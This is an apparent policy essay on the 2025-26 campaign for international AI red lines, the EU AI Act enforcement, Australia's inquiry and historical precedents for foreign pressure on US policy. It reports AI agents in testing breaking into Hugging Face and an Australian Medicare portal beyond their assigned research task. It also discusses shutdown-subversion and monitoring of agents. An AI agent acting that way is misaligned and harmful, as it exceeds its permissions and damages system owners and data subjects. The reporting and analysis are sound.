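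The cyberattack example is more specific. It describes systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A regulator could try to test whether a system does this, although the result would depend on how good the defenders are.

The organizers also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both made during the Cold War, as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. Their other precedent is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaigners produced even though the largest military powers refused to join. It fits AI badly because a country that gives up land mines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does. If the United States did not join a ban on self-copying AI, the ban would miss most of the companies that could build it.

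To enforce the red lines, the organizers propose a treaty, national laws to carry it out, and an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the necessary laws, and it had not passed even the disclosure and audit rules in the FRONTIER Act.

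### How far governments had come by December 2026

The campaign published a list of steps that could lead to an agreement by the deadline. It is fair to judge the campaign by these steps because its organizers chose them.

| Step the organizers proposed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Willing countries take the idea to the G7, the G20 and BRICS** | Twenty-two leaders called for control of frontier models but set no limits |
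| **The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on verifiable red lines** | The panel described the dangers of AI agents in a brief |
| **Governments endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February** | The campaign reports a workshop there, but no endorsement |
| **The UN's Global Dialogue in July produces a summary of red lines** | In November the secretary-general was still asking countries to use the Dialogue to agree on "common baselines" |
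| **A UN resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations** | Neither had started negotiations on a general AI treaty |

The declaration by the 22 leaders is the closest governments have come to international red lines. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026, and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission were among those who joined. They asked companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Such thresholds are a kind of line, but the leaders did not define any, and crossing one would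 lead governments to meet rather than impose a ban.

Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Britain and France were also missing at the launch. The British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", which in effect moves past the campaign's deadline (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next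 day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and ways to evaluate them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

Autonomous weapons are another of the campaign's examples, and the one governments have negotiated over longest. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them. On 21 November a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language.

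American advocates were among those activists. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for talk "for the 14th year". The long campaign against autonomous weapons fits the idea that Americans look abroad when they have little access at home, but it is not strong evidence for it, because international law covered weapons long before anyone worried about AI. The campaign's results so far also suggest that needing foreign allies does not give those allies any leverage.

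### Washington's replies

Within days of the Call's launch, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He again rejected global governance of AI at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that his government would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Kratsios warning the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed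 to drift toward global governance".

Two days later, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides would meet by November. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to machines smarter than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes each government's description of the dialogue. China's uses the term AI instead, but they agree that officials will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government promised to refrain from anything.

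On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) was right to put "morally binding" in quotation marks. The accord lists no forbidden capabilities, and its promise of an outside auditor makes it closer to the Illinois law than to the campaign's examples.

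The nearest thing to a red line came in November. After Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By his account, the two most important governments accepted a prohibition.

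But the agreement may cover very little. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions. If only major operations count, a drone that selects and kills one person by itself would be allowed. A human could also be "involved" just by approving a list of targets that nobody has time to check. Bessent described the agreement on 20 November, a day before the Geneva conference ended without binding rules on autonomous weapons.

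These replies suggest that the administration objects less to limits on AI than to international institutions that might enforce them. It will make a deal with China or accept promises from American companies. A campaign for a UN treaty and an inspection agency is asking for the form of agreement this White House likes least.

### Incidents, executives or the campaign?

No known source credits the Global Call with the dialogue or the accord. In their account of their progress, the organizers mention diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but they do not claim that any American decision resulted from their work. They also do not mention the September moves, but this proves little because they appear to have written the account before July.

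Some of their claims are doubtful. They list Vice President JD Vance's and Pope Francis's support for binding international guardrails among developments since the launch. Francis died five months before the launch, and if Vance does support such guardrails, he disagrees with what Trump and Kratsios have told the United Nations.

The timing also suggests that the campaign was not the main cause. Washington gave much the same answer in September 2025 and in February 2026, while the campaign was holding its workshops. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More incidents followed, and by 14 September concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump-Xi meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

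On 23 September, the Security Council also held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France, which held the presidency, convened it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a research center at New York University, the meeting took place amid breaches of government systems by AI agents and calls from inside the industry to slow down. Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

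Company executives had been making their own appeals for months. In June 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic thought slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible, because its models were increasingly helping to build their successors. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an essay nearly the same title in September. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) present company leaders' warnings as the reason for urgent work on international law.

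Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman then briefed the Security Council at the September meeting. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also asked for shared tests for loss of control and for ways to verify what frontier models can do and whether countries keep their commitments. Much of his speech was consistent with the Global Call's position.

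The campaign may have influenced the companies, since some of their senior staff had signed the Call. But OpenAI's leaders had proposed an international agency like the one for atomic energy in May 2023, and Amodei had warned the Senate about AI and biological weapons that July, both more than two years before the Call. The organizers say they are building on earlier statements, so a speaker who repeats one of their ideas may have got it elsewhere.

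The campaign more plausibly had some influence on the Finnish and Norwegian declaration. Officials from the European Union, Canada, Denmark and Singapore attended its workshops, and leaders from all four later signed the declaration. This suggests a connection, but nobody has shown that the workshops led them to sign. The declaration's sponsors pointed to Hugging Face as a warning, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence*.

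Stubb hoped the declaration would press the United States and China to cooperate. They agreed to a dialogue four days after he launched it. This is weak evidence that foreign pressure worked, because AI was on their agenda before the launch and Trump rejected international control the day after it. Xi has influence that a Finnish president lacks, because he can offer to restrain Chinese companies if Trump restrains American ones.

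### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill that most resembles the campaign's demands comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a bill that would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced AI development would have to stop until that agency had rules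 and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The definition could lead to disputes because the summary gives no minimum number of tasks and does not specify which humans a system would have to match. A company could argue that its model falls short of the best experts, while the agency could reply that the model already outperforms most people at coding, mathematics and translation. Depending on the full text, the permanent ban might apply to some models now on sale.

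| The campaign's example of a red line | Closest provision in the sponsors' summary |
|---|---|
| **Leaving nuclear launch or critical command decisions to AI** | None |
| **Weapons that kill without meaningful human control** | None |
| **Social scoring and mass surveillance** | None |
| **AI that poses as a human** | None |
| **AI that generates child sexual abuse material or covertly manipulates minors** | None |
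| **Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion** | None specific |
| **Uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure** | The agency would supervise removal of the ability to conduct unauthorized cyberattacks |
| **Systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction** | None specific, though the agency would monitor dangerous capabilities |
| **Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorization** | None specific, though the pause might stop some of this work |
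| **Systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control** | The agency would supervise removal of the ability to subvert shutdown commands |

Only two of the campaign's ten examples have a clear counterpart in the bill, and even these work differently. The campaign's shutdown example would prohibit developing a system that people cannot turn off. Common Dreams describes the bill as a similar prohibition, but according to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of the dangerous capability, so a developer might be able to keep a model after fixing it.

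The main prohibition in Sanders and Casar's bill, on superintelligence, is not among the campaign's examples of red lines and is far more drastic than most of them. The campaign's organizers want limits that nearly every government could accept while innovation continues, but the bill would halt the industry's most advanced work.

The campaign and the bill's sponsors both want international agreements, but the campaign wants governments to agree first and then pass national laws. Sanders and Casar would start by banning superintelligence in the United States and making it American policy to seek agreements against it elsewhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their tools would include export controls, which put pressure on other countries. Unlike activists in the boomerang pattern, they want their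 own government to press foreign ones.

The sponsors' summary does not mention the Global Call, and there is no public evidence that the campaign's organizers helped write the bill or that its sponsors credit them. Neither Sanders nor Casar is among the prominent signatories the campaign lists. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack, and Common Dreams presents the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

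Sanders does cite outside campaigns in at least one bill. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would halt data center construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. Its opening passages cite warnings from AI company executives and from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

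Those two appeals are a much better match for the September bill, which combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that already lobbies and polls at home. People from many countries signed its statements, so the bill's origins are not purely domestic, but Sanders did not need a UN campaign to find those statements. Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark also signed the Global Call, which makes it harder to separate one appeal's influence from another's.

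The New York and Illinois bills share an audit clause almost word for word. Similar overlap with the Global Call would be clear evidence of its influence, but nothing in the sponsors' summary matches the Call that closely. California's SB 53 covers models that evade human control, but its drafters finished before the Call appeared. If either influenced the other, the bill more likely influenced the campaign, since Wiener and Encode joined the campaign.

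The organizers also use American events to support their case. On their website they cite Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and an open letter in which more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies to uphold the same limits. These domestic disputes helped the international campaign, and the help may well have gone mostly in that direction so far.

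### Human control of nuclear launch

One of the campaign's example red lines is that a human being, not an AI system, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This rule appears in both American policy and an international statement, so their dates can show which came first.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **October 2022** | The Defense Department's Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" |
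| **26 April 2023** | Members of Congress introduce the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act |
| **16 November 2024** | Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| **23 December 2024** | Biden signs the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which makes human control part of American policy on AI and nuclear weapons |
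| **22 September 2025** | The Global Call appears, and its organizers cite the American-Chinese agreement |

Almost 19 months before the Lima statement, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill to write the Pentagon's existing policy into law by denying federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill. The provision it adopted in the defense act is weaker, because it states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions, but sets no penalty.

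Biden signed the defense act five weeks after the Lima statement, but the agreement with China probably didn't prompt Congress to include the provision. Members had been working on the act for most of 2024, and the provision restates what the Pentagon had said two years earlier. The Global Call came too late to have influenced the agreement or the act.

In this case American officials asked other countries to adopt a domestic rule. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American commitment, and six months later Xi did so in Lima. Congress could not have achieved this through legislation, because American law does not bind China. The Lima statement is not backed by inspections, however, and either government could quietly change its practice.

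Nuclear launch was also an unusually easy red line to draw. The Pentagon did not want a machine to make the decision, no American company stood to lose a product, and the president kept his authority. A ban on AI that improves itself without authorization would have none of these advantages. Anthropic and OpenAI are already using their models to speed up their research, and neither would want to stop before knowing that Chinese developers had.

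## Foreign regulators acting on American companies

A foreign government can regulate an American company that sells in its market without a treaty or the president's consent. Since August 2026, officials in Brussels and members of the Australian parliament have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other people's computers. Much of the information came from the companies and the press, so these inquiries did not follow the steps of the boomerang.

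The law professor Anu Bradford calls the strongest form of this influence the Brussels effect. A company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market sometimes follows that market's rules everywhere, because operating under two sets of rules would cost more. A chatbot maker can easily show Europeans a different consent screen, but training a separate frontier model for them would be very expensive.

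### What Europe requires of model makers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the basic duties, which are to prepare technical documentation, explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

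The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack.

The Act bans a few uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, one of the red-lines campaign's examples. It exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it offers campaigners little on the issue where Americans have the least access at home.

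On 10 July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. This resembles the release bans that governors blocked in California and New York, except that the company chooses the limit. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge that limit.

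The Code also affects how a company organizes itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, explains that a company must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. At an American developer, most of them will probably work in the United States.

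### Enforcement starts with questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with 20 billion euros in turnover could owe 600 million euros, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

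The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, since he represents model providers in Europe and saw the process firsthand. It also fits the original news report, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

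One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Arab48 describes the 30 companies' replies as concerning safety and security, but Mondaq separates the two sets more carefully.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", so lawyers could argue about how binding they were. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer simple requests about certain AI systems. But for general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require the information and fine a company that fails to supply it.

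In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. On 6 November, the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

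Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, says the AI Office is already investigating the two companies. This slightly overstates the situation, because in November Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents in the best-known cases were being tested. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission has a stronger case if an agent was running on a model already on sale in Europe. If the model was unreleased, the company could argue that the Commission has to wait until it reaches the market, and the agent may cause damage before then.

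Americans can use part of this system directly. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send evidence to the office, but European law would do little to protect her job.

### Americans in Brussels and European ideas in American bills

At least one American safety group has lobbied in Brussels for years. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act did not specifically address general-purpose AI, and in 2021 the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover it. OpenAI lobbied too, and Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in 2023 that the company had argued against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

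The institute could lobby freely in Washington, so a lack of access at home doesn't explain its work in Brussels. It also asked for rules on companies, which is consistent with seeing little point in diplomatic pressure on the White House. But it is an unusually international organization, and smaller American groups may not make the same choice.

California's SB 53 and the Code both rely on safety frameworks and incident reports, but this doesn't show that California copied Europe. Wiener expanded SB 53 to cover frameworks in July 2025, the same week the final Code appeared. Drafts of the Code had been public for months, so his staff could have used them. But AI companies had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and SB 1047 required safety protocols before anyone had drafted the Code.

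Bill Cunningham's unsuccessful Illinois bill is a clearer case of American legislators using European rules. Under the bill, following EU safety requirements would have counted toward an exemption from liability.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

Australia had no comparable AI law when an OpenAI agent hacked into one of its government websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. In June 2026 the agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

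OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company did not raise it when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff didn't see it until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

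An Australian parliamentary committee already examining AI called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined. The committee has no practical way to compel a witness in California, but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

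Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that Kwon apologized, promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, the company now monitored its training environments in real time, with an alarm for forbidden uses of the internet. Kwon said these changes had let OpenAI tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had taken at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after documenting it.

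Kwon also told the committee that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

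It is hard to tell how much of this the inquiry caused. OpenAI had found the Medicare breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face hack, so that review began before the Australians knew anything. The faster notice to New South Wales is the best evidence of Australian influence, but it is only one case, and OpenAI was also under pressure elsewhere.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its agencies. One asks the government to "consider" requiring AI incident reports, as UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* correctly states. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes that recommendation, but its headline says Australia will require the reports. Other duties under consideration include independent assessments and safety controls throughout a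 model's development.

The Australian government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, and may make it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The federal police have not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Australia wants companies to train models there because it believes this would give its officials more access and influence, so it has some reason not to be too harsh with them.

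American politics is already part of the Australian debate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited the American midterms to support his view that AI companies need public consent.

### Threats from Washington

The American government can retaliate against countries that regulate American companies. President Trump's memorandum of 21 February 2025, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*, makes it official policy to respond with tariffs and other measures when foreign taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies in a discriminatory or disproportionate way. Trump's administration decides what counts as disproportionate, so a large fine under the AI Act could easily qualify.

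In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that had digital taxes or regulations. That December, after the EU fined Musk's social network X, the US Trade Representative's office warned that European service companies, including Mistral, could face fees or restrictions.

The State Department has also used visa restrictions. On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced them for foreigners responsible for censoring Americans, and he objected to officials who demanded that American platforms adopt global rules on content. In December the department barred five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the first draft of the AI Act. The department objected to his work on the EU's law on online platforms rather than AI.

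These measures mainly concerned online speech, taxes and competition. The administration has also opposed the AI rules directly. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the draft Code. The EU published the Code anyway, most of the large American developers signed, and the Commission sent its first requests within weeks of gaining its powers. Trade threats have not stopped enforcement, but they may still make the Commission reluctant to impose a heavy fine or take an American model off the market.

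### What changes inside the United States

Foreign rules affect Americans differently depending on whether a company can limit its response to one market.

| Foreign measure | Can the company limit it to that market? | Likely effect in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawing a model from sale** | Yes | None directly, because the model can stay on sale |
| **Incident reports to foreign officials** | Largely | Little, unless the officials publish them or warn others |
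| **Outside testing before release** | Only if it sells different versions | Possibly a safer model |
| **Protection of a model's weights** | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy | Much the same protection |
| **Live monitoring of agents in training** | No, if all its models train in the same systems | The same monitoring |
| **Assigning responsibility for systemic risk** | Hardly, since the same managers run the company | More attention to risk, if the managers have real authority |

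OpenAI's monitoring is the clearest example of a company changing its conduct in the United States. If it works as Kwon described, it also protects American websites from agents that OpenAI is training. But he described a company policy, which OpenAI could abandon without breaking Australian law.

Foreign rules can also cover incidents that American law does not. The Medicare breach apparently injured nobody, so California would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. American advocates could cite the support for mandatory reporting that Kwon expressed in Sydney when they ask California legislators to widen the state's definition of a reportable incident.

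American advocates have much less control over a foreign regulator's priorities. The European Commission answers to Europeans, who may be satisfied if a company keeps a risky product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation, but released it in the United States.

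## Earlier American causes and the part foreign pressure played

Foreign regulators can change how American companies behave, but outsiders have a harder time influencing the American government. Four earlier causes suggest when they have succeeded. Each had an international side, and in each Americans had at least some way to campaign at home. Foreign opinion mattered most for civil rights, while Washington was competing with Moscow for the loyalty of new countries in Asia and Africa.

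### Civil rights in the Cold War

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) fought segregation largely in the federal courts because much of Southern politics was closed to it. Even in 1964, according to the legal historian Michael Klarman, only 6.7 percent of eligible Black Mississippians were registered to vote. AI safety advocates have never faced anything similar, so the comparison is loose.

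On 23 October 1947 the NAACP also petitioned the United Nations. Its *An Appeal to the World*, written mainly by W.E.B. Du Bois, argued that Mississippi threatened the United States more than Russia did. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Mary Dudziak, 1988) describes the response. Eleanor Roosevelt, who belonged to both the NAACP's board and the American delegation to the UN, refused to introduce the petition because she feared it would hurt the country's reputation. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, but the UN Commission on Human Rights rejected this in December. Walter White, who led the NAACP, noticed that Britain, South Africa and the Soviet Union all wanted copies of the petition. He thought they feared that UN action on it would set a precedent for examining their own conduct.

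The UN did nothing, but newspapers in many countries covered the petition. Attorney General Tom Clark said he was humiliated that there could be any basis for it, and he announced that he would enlarge the Justice Department's Civil Rights Section.

Dudziak argues more broadly that segregation damaged American foreign policy, and that federal officials supported civil rights partly to limit the damage. Soviet newspapers reported lynchings in detail. In 1946 Dean Acheson, then acting secretary of state, wrote that American diplomats often found it "next to impossible to formulate a satisfactory answer to our critics". The next year a hotel in Mississippi refused to lodge Haiti's agriculture minister with the other guests at a conference, and Haiti's ambassador complained to the secretary of state.

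The Justice Department took this argument to the Supreme Court in December 1952, when it filed a brief against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Dudziak (2004) points out in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that the only reason the department gave for taking part was the harm to foreign relations.

The Court ruled against segregated schools in May 1954. Its opinion does not mention the Cold War, and the government's brief shows only what its lawyers thought would persuade the justices. But some justices had heard foreign criticism of American racism themselves. When William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he was asked was why America tolerated lynching. Dudziak treats foreign policy as one critical factor, along with moral conviction and pressure from Black Americans.

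Foreign pressure is easier to see in a smaller case. An Alabama judge sentenced Jimmy Wilson, a Black handyman, to death for a robbery of $1.95, and in 1958 the sentence became news around the world. Governor James Folsom received about a thousand letters a day, many from abroad, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent him a telegram about the international interest. According to Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2025 edition), Folsom hurried to grant clemency to end what he called the "international hullabaloo". He also had less to fear from voters because Alabama did not let governors serve two terms in a row. The clemency saved Wilson's life, but Alabama did not change its laws.

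Foreign critics could also be satisfied with less than desegregation. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend Central High School, and newspapers abroad praised him. Arkansas then adopted complicated pupil-assignment rules that let officials keep much of the segregation. When the Supreme Court upheld such rules in Southern states, the foreign papers that had followed Little Rock closely did not report it. In *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (1997), Dudziak concludes that an image of constitutional equality was enough to meet the government's foreign policy needs.

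Klarman gives the Cold War a smaller role. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights*, a review of his work, he lists it alongside Black migration to the North, which increased Black political power, and the Second World War, which discredited racist ideas. He also accepts other historians' evidence that the violent suppression of protests in Birmingham and Selma led to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If that evidence is right, domestic protest probably did more than foreign opinion to produce the two laws.

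*Brown and Red* (2022), by Gregory Briker and Justin Driver, accepts that the Cold War shaped *Brown* but shows that segregationists also saw themselves as fighting communism. They argued that integration would divide the country and concentrate power in Washington, as communists supposedly wanted. Both sides could therefore use the Soviet threat to support their position. Members of Congress now use competition with China in a similar way in AI policy, with some citing it against state safety laws and others citing it for tighter controls on chips.

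Activists who appealed abroad could also be punished at home. In 1951 the Civil Rights Congress, a left-wing group, accused the United States of genocide in another UN petition. When the group's leader, William Patterson, came home, the government seized his passport. Dudziak argues that the Cold War gave moderate activists leverage while silencing more radical ones.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze was mainly a domestic campaign for an international agreement, so it resembles the red-lines campaign more closely than the civil rights movement does. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because the freeze would bind both countries, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone.

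Activists began with local votes. More than 160 Vermont towns backed the nuclear freeze in 1981 and 1982, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Vermont*. In 1982 voters in nine states and the District of Columbia considered freeze measures, which won everywhere except Arizona. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) puts the total vote in favor at more than eleven million. But Ranney (1983) found that turnout on the measures averaged 37.6 percent, slightly below the 40.2 percent for all the year's referendums, so the issue apparently did not draw unusually many voters. The votes also had no direct effect on weapons, because towns could not cancel missiles in the way that a town in 2026 could ban a data center.

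On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Just before the vote, Reagan's supporters amended it so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Neither the Senate nor President Reagan ever agreed to a freeze.

In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found through statistical analysis that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. The correlation alone could mislead, because a dangerous arms race might cause both protests and negotiations, but Knopf also examined individual cases.

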